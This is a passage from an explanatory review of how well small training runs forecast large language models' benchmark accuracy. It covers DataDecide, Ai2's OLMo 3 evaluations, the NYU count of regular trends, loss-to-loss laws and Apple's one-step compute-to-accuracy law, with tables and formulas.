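| MMLU | 9.8 / 35.9 | 89% / 92% | 4.3% / 0.4% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 / 29.0 | 60% / 62% | 7.6% / 27.8% |

Decision accuracy improved on 90% of the benchmarks, and forecast error fell on 73%. The gains were largest on mathematics and programming tasks that small models can hardly solve.

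These gains don't carry over directly to a forecast of accuracy, because Heineman and colleagues used bits per byte for the large models as well as the small ones. The decision accuracy of 95% on MBPP measures how well bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large models. Likewise, forecasting bits per byte needs only step 1, so the error of 2.1% on ARC-Challenge excludes any error from step 2.

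### DataDecide: ranking small models against fitting curves

The 25 training sets in these tests come from DataDecide, a suite of 1,050 models that Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) released to find out how best to choose training data. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each set, with three random seeds and 100 tokens per parameter. The sets include well-known public collections and variants with different filtering or mixing. The correct ranking of the sets is the one at 1 billion parameters, based on accuracy averaged over the ten OLMES benchmarks and three seeds. Even at that size, the standard deviation between runs on the same data could be up to 2 points on a benchmark.

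Twenty-five training sets form 300 pairs. Ranking the sets by the scores of models with 150 million parameters identified the better set in about 80% of these pairs. Each of those models needs about 2% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter model.

Magnusson and colleagues compared ranking models of a single size with eight versions of a fitted scaling law. Their standard version was the two-stage method with compute as the only input to step 1. Other versions removed the loss floor, added an artificial point at perfect accuracy, left out early checkpoints or went from compute to accuracy in a single step. They fitted each version separately to every training set and tried many combinations of model sizes. No version gave better decisions than single-size ranking for the same compute.

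The forecasts were reasonable. When fitted to every model size below 1 billion parameters, the standard version missed by 3.1 points on average and the best version by 2.6. But one version with separate terms for parameters and tokens missed by 65 points, probably because all the models had the same ratio of tokens to parameters, so the fit couldn't separate the two effects.

An error of 3 points is large when the candidates are close together. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026), an audit of the DataDecide results, puts the gap between the best and worst training sets at 7.6 points of average accuracy. Because each training set gets its own fitted curve, the errors differ between sets and can change the ranking. Fitting a curve also divides the compute among several model sizes, whereas a developer who only wants a ranking can use all of it on one larger size.

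Ranking training sets at one model size fails when one set is better for small models and another for large ones. A fitted law could in principle predict such a crossing. Magnusson and colleagues often saw the curves cross but found it hard to tell true crossings from noise, and the 80% success rate implies that true ones are fairly rare in this range. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes a system for cleaning web text, argues instead that rankings often change beyond about 1 billion parameters, and it proposes using two-stage forecasts to choose the data. DataDecide can't settle this because its largest models are only about that size.

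Decision accuracy is also a poor measure of how serious the mistakes are. As *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* points out, a ranking that puts the worst training set first and leaves the others in the right order gets only 24 of the 300 pairs wrong. Its decision accuracy is 92%, higher than any of DataDecide's smaller model sizes achieved, but a developer who followed it would pick the worst training set. Small models may not make this mistake, but a developer should check the top candidates again at a larger size.

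### Which measure to use in the small models

Magnusson and colleagues also tested likelihoods instead of accuracy as the measure for small models, while still measuring large models by accuracy. When they used the average probability of the correct answer, decision accuracy exceeded 80% on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks with 0.01% of the target model's compute, about what it takes to train a model with 10 million parameters.

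The method didn't work for mathematics. On two mathematics benchmarks, decisions were about as accurate as guessing, whichever measure the researchers used for the small models. More than 80% of decisions were correct only when the researchers used likelihood for both the small and large models, as Heineman and colleagues did. A small model's likelihoods can therefore predict a large model's likelihoods on mathematics without predicting how many problems the large model will solve.

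The advantage of likelihood also shrinks with scale. Within a factor of ten of the target's compute, accuracy and measures that penalise probability on wrong options tended to give better decisions than likelihood. Likelihood ignores the wrong options, which seems to matter more once models can answer many of the questions.

*Item Response Scaling Laws* reduces the number of questions instead. It borrows a model from human testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test taker's ability θ, the question's difficulty z and how sharply the question separates strong from weak, d:

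probability correct = 1 / (1 + exp(−d(θ − z)))

Ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, so it replaces loss as the variable between compute and accuracy. After calibration on existing models' answers, a program picks the most informative questions for each new model. With 50 questions per benchmark, this method chose between training sets at least as well as the traditional fit. Evaluation takes much less compute this way, but someone must first collect the answers for the calibration.

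### How Ai2 redesigned its evaluations for Olmo 3

Ai2 applied these results to its next family of models. *Olmo 3* describes OlmoBaseEval, a collection of 43 tasks with an Easy suite for small models, which scores answers in bits per byte, and a Main suite for large ones. Ai2 ran the tasks on 25 OLMo ladder models and 70 open models from other sources to check that each suite was informative at its intended scale.

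They then measured noise over the last 50 checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B and signal across ten outside models with similar compute. This led to several changes:

- They replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where those existed.
- They removed BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, because models kept switching between mostly answering yes and mostly answering no.
- They took CruxEval, which asks what a short program will output or which input it received, out of the average for programming. It tests a useful skill, but its noise would have swamped the other tasks.
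- For programming tasks, they generated more attempts per problem, which gives a steadier estimate of the success rate.

Signal and Noise also grouped tasks that ranked the 70 outside models similarly, with some adjustments by hand, and compared average scores within each group. Changes to training data are usually meant to improve an ability such as programming, not the score on a single test.

To choose the data mix, Ai2 trained many models with 30 million parameters, each on a different mix, and fitted a formula that predicts bits per byte on each task from the mix. It then searched for the mix with the lowest predicted average. This procedure uses one small model size and never converts loss into accuracy, so it avoids step 2. It works only if the best mix for a tiny model is also good for one a thousand times larger.

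Ai2 set aside four benchmarks and didn't run Olmo 3 on them before its release. The 32B model scored higher than OLMo 2 32B on all four, which suggests that Ai2 hadn't merely tuned the model to its own tests. *Olmo 3* presents the model's strong results as evidence that the evaluation design works. But Ai2 also changed the data and the training recipe, and it didn't train a comparison model using decisions from the old evaluations, so the results can't show how much the new evaluations contributed.

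## The New York University meta-analysis: how many benchmarks follow a regular trend

Forecasters usually leave out benchmarks that look hard to predict. Gadre and colleagues kept 17 of 46 tasks for their main average, and Bhagia and colleagues dropped two of ten benchmarks. Good forecasts for the benchmarks they keep don't show how common predictable benchmarks are. Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho of New York University tried to count them in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025). They plotted accuracy against validation loss for all 46 tasks in the Gadre testbed, without training new models, and concluded that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably.

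### What counted as a regular trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho start from the best case, in which a straight line relates accuracy to loss once the forecaster has transformed one or both of them:

f(accuracy) = a × g(loss) + b

If a forecaster plots error against exp(−γL) instead of L, the exponential link, error = ε − k · exp(−γL), becomes a straight line with slope −k, which is easy to extend to larger models.

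The three researchers fitted the exponential link to every task and reported how much of the variation in accuracy it explained. But they sorted the tasks by looking at the plots, with no numerical cut-off. A task counted as predictable if accuracy rose as loss fell, without too much scatter around the trend. They didn't want their conclusion to depend on one formula, and they argued that researchers could disagree about a formal criterion as easily as about individual tasks.

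They sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups. The examples here come partly from other work:

- Flat: accuracy doesn't change, or the scatter hides any trend. The models in the Gadre testbed stayed around chance on MathQA.
- Noisy: accuracy rises but varies widely around the trend. The programming exercises in MBPP+ also gave noisy scores, even between late checkpoints of one model.
- Non-monotonic: accuracy switches between rising and falling. CommonsenseQA did this in the Gadre testbed.
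- Inverse: accuracy falls as loss improves. A well-known case from outside the 46 tasks is Memo Trap, in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). The model has to give a famous saying a new ending, and larger models more often write the original one, probably because they have memorised it better.
- Sudden improvement: accuracy is flat, rises abruptly and then levels off. Gadre and colleagues saw an abrupt change on a set of computer-science exercises.

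### How a change of set-up alters the trend

Changing the validation text can reverse a comparison between two training sets. Lourie, Hu and Cho showed this with models that Gadre and colleagues had trained, some on C4 and others on RedPajama. On HellaSwag, both groups followed the same curve when their scores were plotted against loss on C4. When the scores were plotted against loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored much higher at a given loss. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models did better at a given loss on C4, but the C4 models did better at a given loss on code.

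Some invented numbers show how this can happen. C4 contains very little code, so a model trained on it predicts code badly:

| Training set | Loss on C4 | Loss on code | CoQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 40% |
| RedPajama | 2.9 | 1.4 | 40% |

The models trained on RedPajama and C4 are equally good at CoQA, but which training set looks better depends on the text used to measure loss. RedPajama looks better when loss is measured on C4, because its model reaches 40% at a higher loss. When loss is measured on code, the C4 model reaches 40% at the higher loss, so C4 looks better.

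The choice of validation text therefore changes how training sets rank at equal loss, but not any model's benchmark score. A developer who trains the ladder and the target on the same data can still forecast with either text if both curves are regular. The reversal is a problem for anyone who compares training sets by loss or fits one link function to models trained on different data.

In a second comparison, the researchers kept the validation text fixed and changed the testbed. Ten tasks appear in both the Gadre testbed and DataDecide. The researchers measured loss on C4 for 200 DataDecide checkpoints, with 20 million to 1 billion parameters, and found three tasks whose trends differed between the testbeds:

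- CommonsenseQA was non-monotonic in the Gadre testbed but followed a clean trend in DataDecide.
- BoolQ showed no trend in DataDecide, because those checkpoints covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend was easier to see in the Gadre testbed, which covered a wider range.
- MMLU scores rose in both, but the shape of the trend and the amount of scatter differed greatly.

The testbeds differ in model architecture, prompts, answer format and the number of solved examples in the prompt. The software that Gadre and colleagues used also gave CommonsenseQA fewer answer options. Because the testbeds differ in all these ways at once, it isn't possible to tell from the comparison which difference mattered for CommonsenseQA.

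A bug in that software also gave Social IQa incorrect answer labels in the version used for at least some of the Gadre results, so Lourie, Hu and Cho left the benchmark out of their analysis. When labels are wrong, a better model can score lower, so a forecaster who sees an odd trend should check the labels first.

### What the 39% depends on

The count is based mostly on very small models. Only nine of the 104 models in the Gadre testbed have more than 411 million parameters. Benchmark accuracy that is flat in this range may start to improve in larger models. Krajewski and colleagues found that extrapolation is reliable only above a compute threshold that differs between tasks, and that fits below it can be brittle.

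Models probably scored near chance on many of the irregular tasks. Gadre and colleagues had filtered out 29 of the 46 tasks because small models scored too close to guessing, leaving 17. At least 11 of the 28 irregular tasks were therefore among those removed, and probably many more. Weak models don't explain every case, since CommonsenseQA passed the filter and was still non-monotonic. And a trend that appears only in larger models doesn't help a developer whose ladder contains only models too small to show it.

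Training data can also keep a trend flat. Krajewski and colleagues found that a model trained only on C4 kept improving at general question answering, while its scores on code and mathematics fell back towards chance. C4 was one of the three training sets in the Gadre testbed.

Poor tuning is a less likely cause of the irregular trends, although Gadre and colleagues tuned their small models only at 20 tokens per parameter and reused the settings at other ratios, and Lourie and colleagues later argued that benchmark forecasts compound the tuning problems of loss forecasts. A badly tuned model usually has both a higher loss and a lower accuracy, which moves it along the curve of accuracy against loss and shouldn't make the curve irregular.

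The count also uses general validation loss, but the choice of loss seems to matter less than model size and test format. In the OLMo ladder, all eight benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, had a clean curve from task loss to accuracy, but forecasts through general loss on C4 were no worse on average. CommonsenseQA also followed a clean trend against C4 loss in DataDecide. Neither kind of loss measures the probability of the wrong options, but Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that forecasters might be able to fit scaling laws to those probabilities as well.

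The linearity requirement is weaker than it sounds, because some transformation will straighten any steadily rising curve, including a sigmoid. In an earlier version of the paper, Lourie, Hu and Cho described the sudden-improvement group as tasks that a sigmoid fits better. Meta and Bhagia et al. both used a sigmoid as their link function, so they could have counted these tasks as regular. The published version makes the more practical objection that a sigmoid is difficult to extrapolate, which applies mainly when the ladder ends on the flat part of the curve. Inverse and non-monotonic trends are a more serious problem, because no steadily rising curve can fit them.

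The figure of 39% is also imprecise. Even if the 46 tasks were a random sample of all benchmarks, which they aren't, the 95% interval would run from about 25% to 53%. Lourie, Hu and Cho say only that benchmark forecasts are unreliable under current practice, and that better techniques may overcome the difficulties. The count is good evidence that a forecaster has to check each benchmark for a regular trend, but poor evidence about what share of benchmarks a larger ladder could forecast.

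### Irregular trends that a neural network can predict

A benchmark that doesn't fit one formula may still be predictable in another way. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), including Lourie and Cho, tested this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* by replacing the fixed curve with NeuNeu, a neural network with 19.5 million parameters. Its inputs are a model's accuracy at earlier checkpoints, the compute between those checkpoints, and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 individual tokens of validation text. An average loss would not show how those probabilities are distributed.

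The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 DataDecide runs, each scored on 66 tasks. They then used it to predict accuracy over the last 80% of new training runs from the first 20%. Its predictions were off by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 for a sigmoid fitted to each task. The sigmoid did worse even though the researchers gave it the true later loss, which removed any error from step 1.

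The table gives the average error in points. The second column gives the error from always predicting the task's average accuracy in the training runs.

| Benchmark | Always the average | Sigmoid | NeuNeu |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 6.6 | 4.0 | 0.5 |
| PIQA | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| MMLU | 3.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| BoolQ | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

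On HellaSwag, nearly all of the sigmoid's error came from the method, since NeuNeu removed most of it. BoolQ seems hard to predict by any method, because even NeuNeu did only slightly better than the constant guess.

Past accuracy was more useful than average loss. A version of the network that saw only earlier accuracies beat the sigmoid on nine of the ten OLMES benchmarks. Adding the average probability of the validation tokens made its predictions worse on eight of them. NeuNeu did better than both versions on all ten, so the validation text contains useful information that averaging removes.

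Hu and colleagues compared the methods under conditions that don't match a ladder forecast. They fitted one sigmoid per task to runs on 24 different training sets, whereas a ladder normally uses one training set. NeuNeu also needs data from the first fifth of the target model's training run, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to start that run. But the result addresses one part of the meta-analysis by showing that some tasks develop predictably even though a simple curve fits them badly.

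### Forecasting groups of similar questions

A benchmark can look irregular because it mixes questions of different difficulty. Models may already answer the easy questions while the hard ones are still out of reach, so the total score can rise, pause and rise again. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) lists clustering, which separates out the predictable questions, as one remedy for noisy benchmark forecasts. Xu and colleagues, at ByteDance, developed this method. It has five steps:

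1. Sample 100 answers to every question from each small model. The share of right answers at each model size, listed from the smallest model to the largest, describes the question's difficulty.
2. Group questions with similar lists. The program limits how different the questions in a group can be, sets a minimum group size and puts outliers aside.
3. Fit a curve from compute to accuracy for each group. Keep only groups whose curve clearly rises and has a high enough upper limit.
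4. Extrapolate each of these groups to the target's compute, and average the results in proportion to group size.
5. Convert that average into a score on the full benchmark, using a smooth rising curve fitted to the results of existing models.

The curve in the third step is

accuracy = g + (1 − g) · exp(−aC^−b − c)

where g is the accuracy of guessing and c sets the upper limit. The method never measures loss, but it derives this formula from a loss law. If task loss is aC^−b + c, then exp(−loss) is the probability of the right answer, and the rest of the formula adjusts for lucky guesses.

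Grouping questions with similar probabilities of a right answer makes it more accurate to estimate their average probability from their average loss. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% on one question and 10% on another. The average probability is 50%, but converting the average loss into a probability gives only 30%. If the probabilities are instead 60% and 50%, both calculations give about 55%.

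For the 70B model that Xu and colleagues forecast, the table compares the errors, in points, of clustering and of a forecast through general loss.

| Benchmark | Through loss | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 9.4 | 2.7 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| BBH (hard BIG-bench tasks) | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 5.5 | 2.4 |
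| AGIEval (exam questions) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| Average | 5.29 | 1.55 |

The predictable groups contained 94% of the questions in MMLU-Pro but only 53% of those in BBH, so the last step has to account for nearly half of BBH. This step assumes that a model which does better on the predictable questions also does better on the others. To fit it, the researchers could use outside models such as Qwen2-72B, much as Meta used Llama 2. A simpler version, which grouped the questions with a different algorithm and left out this last step, had an average error of 2.24 points.

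The average error of 1.55 points may be too favourable because Xu and colleagues compared clustering algorithms on this same target model. Three alternatives had average errors between 2.5 and 3.1 points. They also tested the method on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, with 32 billion in use at a time. The average error was 3.11 points, and the error on MBPP was 8.11 points. A simple curve from compute to accuracy had an average error of 3.95 points on the same model. The researchers had formed the groups using models that were not mixtures of experts, which may partly explain the method's larger errors here.

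### Which benchmarks have forecast well

These have forecast well:

- Averages over many tasks, as in the Gadre testbed.
- Large multiple-choice tests in ranked classification, when the ladder models score above chance. Examples from the OLMo ladder are MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

Results for these conflict:

- Short factual answers. Heineman and colleagues forecast TriviaQA well, but the loss-based forecast that Xu and colleagues tested did badly on it.
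- School science questions. Meta came close on ARC-Challenge, but the OLMo ladder missed badly.
- CommonsenseQA, whose trend depended on the testbed.

These have forecast badly:

- Mathematics and programming with written answers, when the forecast goes through general loss.
- Yes/no questions, such as BoolQ.
- OpenBookQA, in the OLMo ladder.
- Any benchmark on which all the ladder models guess, such as MMLU in the lettered format.

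## LLMs on the Line: how training data shifts the curve

Step 2 assumes that models with the same loss have the same accuracy. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama and showed that this assumption can fail when the training data differ. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) tested which choices matter by changing the training data, tokenizer, architecture, model size, context length and optimiser settings one at a time, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. Only the training data had a large effect.

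### Loss-to-loss laws

The study relies on a loss-to-loss law, which predicts a model's loss on one text from its loss on another. The formula comes from Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*:

L_y = K · (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

For a benchmark forecast, L_x is general validation loss and L_y is task loss. E_x and E_y are the lowest values of these losses that a model could reach with this kind of training data, given unlimited size and tokens. K and κ are fitted.

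When κ is 1, the law is a straight line. When κ is below 1, task loss falls faster as general loss approaches its floor, which is what Brandfonbrener and colleagues saw on most benchmarks. They saw the opposite when models trained on text with little or no code were tested on pure code, where each further improvement in English reduced the loss on code by less.

A loss-to-loss law covers only half of step 2, because a forecaster who starts from general loss still has to turn task loss into accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured task loss, not accuracy, so they could study benchmarks on which their models scored no better than chance. One set of models never beat chance on ARC-Challenge or OpenBookQA, but their task loss still followed the law on both. Without accuracy measurements, the study doesn't show whether models with equal task loss also have equal accuracy.

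### Changing one thing at a time

The researchers trained transformers with Llama's design and Mamba models, ranging from 59 to 420 million parameters. Mamba carries a running summary of the text instead of looking back at earlier tokens. The training sets were C4, FineWeb-Edu (web pages filtered for educational value) and The Pile (a deliberately varied collection) with its copyrighted parts removed. The researchers also used public models with up to 20 billion parameters.

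For most set-ups they had 200 to 800 checkpoints, enough to fit a curve. They then measured the area between the curves of two set-ups that differed in one respect, with loss in bits per byte from 0 to 2:

| What changed | Area between the curves |
|---|---|
| Training data | 0.22 |
| Architecture | 0.02 |
| Model size | 0.02 |
| Context length | 0.02 |
| Optimiser settings | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | 0.01 |

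Dividing by the width of the range gives an average gap of 0.11 bits per byte for training data and at most 0.01 for every other factor. These averages are rough because the range includes losses lower than any model could reach, but the difference between them is too large for that to matter.

An earlier version of the paper ranked the tokenizer as the second-largest influence on the curve, after the data. Even handling the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text differently seemed to shift the curve. The effect nearly disappeared when the researchers measured loss per byte, so it came mostly from the unit of measurement.

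The optimiser result mainly covers changes to the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero). The researchers also tried a second optimiser, but nearly all of those runs failed to converge, and they excluded the failed runs. Their own models had at most about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the experiments provide little evidence about heavy over-training.

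Public models trained on The Pile fell on the same curve as those trained on a deduplicated version of it.

### Equal general loss, different task loss

Four of the models show how the shift affects individual benchmarks. Each had been trained on about 8 billion tokens, and all used the same tokenizer. The losses are per token.

| Loss on | Mamba, C4 | Llama, C4 | Mamba, Pile | Llama, Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
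| FineWeb-Edu text | 3.31 | 3.29 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| HellaSwag | 2.94 | 2.95 | 3.23 | 3.26 |
| PIQA | 3.73 | 3.76 | 4.14 | 4.18 |
| MMLU | 5.04 | 5.33 | 4.51 | 4.46 |
| ARC-Easy | 6.34 | 6.25 | 6.07 | 5.96 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.69 | 5.63 | 5.58 | 5.55 |

A link function based on FineWeb-Edu loss would predict nearly the same accuracy for all four models on every benchmark. But the C4 models predict the right answers better on the two tests of everyday reasoning, and the Pile models do better on the three tests of school and exam knowledge. This pattern holds for both architectures.

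The differences largely cancel in the average over the five benchmarks, which is between 4.68 and 4.78 for all four models. Forecasting an average, as Gadre and colleagues did, can therefore hide a shift that would make forecasts for single benchmarks inaccurate.

Architecture also matters more on some individual tasks than it does on average. A Mamba and a Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu both had a loss of 2.90 on held-out FineWeb-Edu text, but their ARC-Easy losses were 5.27 and 5.73. One pair of models is too few to tell whether that gap is noise.

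Lourie and colleagues checked accuracy directly for the two normalisation designs they compared. On several tasks, including ARC-Easy, accuracy followed the same trend against pretraining loss for both designs. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence. Their models had at most 134 million parameters, so the check covers only tasks on which models this small do better than guessing.

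### Carrying a curve to a new training set

A developer who has fitted a ladder on one training set may be able to reuse it for another. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained 88 small models on each of six datasets, which ranged from web pages to pure code. They then paired models that had the same number of parameters and tokens but different training data. The same kind of formula connects the two losses:

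L_new = K · (L_old − E_old)^κ + E_new

Each model's loss is measured on its own kind of text. To carry a loss law over, the developer takes four steps:

1. Fit the loss law to the full ladder on the old data.
2. Train eight small models on the new data, matching the sizes and token counts of eight old ones.
3. Fit K, κ and E_new to the eight pairs.
4. Put the old law's prediction for the target model into the formula.

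For example, suppose the old floor is 1.8, the new floor is 1.5, K is 0.9 and κ is 1 (all invented values). If a target's predicted loss on the old data is 2.2, that loss is 0.4 above the old floor. On the new data, its loss should be 0.36 above the new floor, or 1.86.

Across the six datasets, laws carried over in this way explained 98.6% to 99.1% of the variation in loss among the 88 models on the new data. A law fitted to all 88 models did barely better, and a law fitted only to the eight new runs explained as little as 45%. This test covers only the range of the small models, not extrapolation beyond it.

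A second test did extrapolate, to a model with 3.3 billion parameters and about 20 times the compute of the largest small model. The researchers predicted this model's task loss on the new data, assuming that the developer had already trained a model of the same size on the old data. The table gives relative errors in task loss, averaged over five new training sets.

| Benchmark | Assume the old model's loss | New law from eight runs | Loss-to-loss law |
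|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 9.2% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| MMLU, humanities | 11.0% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 11.5% | 7.6% | 6.4% |
| ARC-Easy | 24.8% | 16.8% | 10.2% |

The first column also shows that, with size and compute fixed, changing the training set changed ARC-Easy loss by about a quarter. The loss-to-loss law removes more than half of that error, but a 10% error is still large. In the OLMo ladder, a 13.3% error in ARC-Easy loss contributed to an accuracy forecast that was 8 points off. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that bad estimates of the floors cause many of the failures and would cause more in longer extrapolations.

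### Why public models seem to share one line

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report a result in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* that seems to contradict this. They compared 31 public models from many developers, with different training data, tokenizers and architectures. Their average scores on 12 benchmarks rose almost in a straight line as loss in bits per character fell. The correlation was −0.93, and the line's typical error was 3.1 points.

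Part of the explanation is the text they measured loss on. They used recent web pages for knowledge and everyday reasoning, Python code from GitHub for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematics. The correlation became much weaker when they used loss on web pages to predict mathematics scores, or loss on code to predict knowledge scores. For MMLU, replacing web pages with textbooks strengthened the correlation from −0.89 to −0.93. A model trained on more mathematics usually also has a lower loss on mathematics papers, so matching the text to the benchmark captures much of the effect of the training data.

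The line is also less precise than the correlation suggests. The two published figures imply a standard deviation of about 8 points in the models' average scores. With that spread, a line with a typical error of 3 points can separate weak models from strong ones, but it can't reliably rank candidates as close together as DataDecide's training sets.

Some models also deviated from the line, apparently because of their training data. The DeepSeek-Coder models scored above it on two programming benchmarks, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the developer had trained them on similar tasks. They excluded the Qwen models from the mathematics fit because a test for memorised text suggested that those models had seen GSM8K and MATH problems in training. Training on benchmark-like problems can raise a model's score without a matching drop in its general loss, which shifts the curve.

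### Equal loss on the same training data

Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that models trained on identical data to equal loss can still differ in downstream accuracy. They generated artificial text from known rules so that they could compute the lowest possible loss, and trained models to nearly that level. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations and measured its accuracy on new tasks.

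Accuracy kept rising when training continued after the loss had levelled off. At equal loss, larger models beat smaller ones by 2.0 to 6.9 points, depending on the dataset. The researchers also trained one model with an extra objective designed to make it less useful for other tasks. Its loss nearly matched that of a normally trained model (3.206 against 3.204), but its accuracy was about 7 points lower on both tasks tested.

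Liu and colleagues attribute the differences to flatness, meaning how little the loss changes when the parameters move slightly. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the randomness of ordinary training keeps pushing a model towards flatter solutions after it has reached the lowest loss. In their experiments, flatter models did better.

These results are weaker evidence against step 2 than they look. Ranked classification uses only a model's output probabilities, so two models that assign the same probabilities choose the same answers, even if their internal representations differ. The classifier in these experiments used those representations directly. Most of the models also predicted masked words instead of the next word. For real text, developers can't yet train a model to the lowest possible loss, and two models with the same average loss may still differ on the few sentences that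 make up a benchmark.

The evidence on model size is also inconsistent. Liu and colleagues found that larger models did better than smaller ones at equal loss, Xu and colleagues found the reverse on one benchmark, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that model size had almost no effect on task loss.

Recent work casts more doubt on the claim that optimiser settings don't matter. *Nexus* (2026) describes an optimiser that, in tests on models with 130 million to 2.3 billion parameters, reaches nearly the same pretraining loss as a standard one but gives better benchmark results. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay. In three of its five groups of models, one with a lower pretraining loss could do worse on downstream tasks. The paper mainly studies how well models learn in later training, so its results matter more for forecasts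 about finished models than about base models.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model improved throughout pretraining, but after fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 2 points lower on several benchmarks than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, which put it level with the one trained on 1.5 trillion.

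Springer and colleagues traced this to models' growing sensitivity to parameter changes. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters of small models, those trained for longer lost more of their ability to predict text. Past some point, this extra damage outweighed the gain from further pretraining. The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run, so they also differed in learning rate, but the decline also appeared in the small models, where each run had a complete learning-rate schedule.

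They saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas the decline in the 1B model began at about 2,500.

### When to refit, and what it costs

Using a link function fitted on one data mix to predict accuracy for another can lead to a wrong ranking. On the OLMo ladder's MMLU curve, a shift of 0.11 bits per byte in task loss near the 7B model's score would change accuracy by about 8 points. A shared link is least reliable for choosing between data mixes, which is one of the main reasons for running small experiments.

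A new architecture, model size or context length can change how much compute it takes to reach a given loss, so the developer needs to refit or extend step 1, which predicts loss from compute. The developer can usually keep the link from loss to accuracy, and can also keep it after a change of tokenizer if loss is measured per byte. After a change of data, the developer should at least train a few models on the new mix and check whether they fall on the old loss-to-accuracy curve.

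Using task loss as the middle variable removes part of the problem, because the developer then measures the shift between general loss and task loss instead of assuming there is none. It doesn't help if the new data change the probabilities models assign to the wrong options.

Refitting the loss curve takes little compute. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' eight small runs need less than 4 × 10^20 FLOPs in total. Refitting the curve from loss to accuracy takes much more, because it needs models that score above chance. On most of the benchmarks that Chen and colleagues tested, a single such model took more than 5 × 10^20 FLOPs. The full OLMo ladder used 3.2% of the 7B target's compute, so building one for each of ten mixes would use about a third of the target's compute. A developer who only wants to rank the mixes can train one small model on each, as in DataDecide, without fitting either curve.

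## Apple's one-step law and other ways to avoid the loss curve

The simplest way to avoid errors in the link from loss to accuracy is to predict accuracy directly from compute. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple published a law that does this in December 2025 and presented it at the ICLR 2026 conference. On the same models, its errors were about a third as large as those of two-stage forecasts. However, the forecasts reached less than ten times the compute of the largest run used for fitting.

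### The law

For models that share one ratio of tokens to parameters, the law is

−ln Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy as a fraction, C is training compute, and A and α are positive constants that the researchers fit separately for each benchmark. When C is very small, the right-hand side is large and Q is close to 0, and Q approaches 1 as C grows.

On multiple-choice benchmarks, Q is accuracy rescaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. For five of these benchmarks, the researchers measured the chance level by training ten tiny models, with less than 10^17 FLOPs each, and averaging their scores. This gave 29% for ARC-Easy and 21.5% for ARC-Challenge, although most questions in both have four options, so guessing should score about 25%. Even a tiny model assigns higher probability to some strings of words than to others, which presumably raises its score on easy questions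 and lowers it on hard ones.

The law makes Q an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute, steepest when Q is 1/e, or about 37%. A sigmoid is steepest halfway up, so the law's curve climbs sooner and levels off more slowly.

Taking logarithms twice turns the law into a straight line, which is easy to fit:

ln(−ln Q) = ln A − α ln C

This transformation magnifies noise near chance. A one-point error in Q changes the left-hand side more than four times as much when Q is 2% as when it is 50%, and the transformation is undefined for a model that scores below chance. Krajewski and colleagues therefore used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance.

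Apple's researchers chose the formula because it matched their data. Xu and colleagues had already derived nearly the same curve from loss for groups of similar questions. By the same reasoning, the one-step law is equivalent to a two-stage law in which loss has no floor and the forecaster fixes the link function in advance as Q = exp(−loss).

### The forecasts for twelve benchmarks

Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models at five token-to-parameter ratios, from 10 to 160. The largest model had 17.6 billion parameters and was trained on 357 billion tokens. The training data was 75% web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning.

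For the main test, Apple's researchers used models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the law to runs between 3 × 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, then forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. They also fitted a broken power law, a more flexible curve with six constants instead of two, whose slope can change at one point. The table gives each law's average error in percentage points.

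| Benchmark | One-step law | Broken power law |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.6 |
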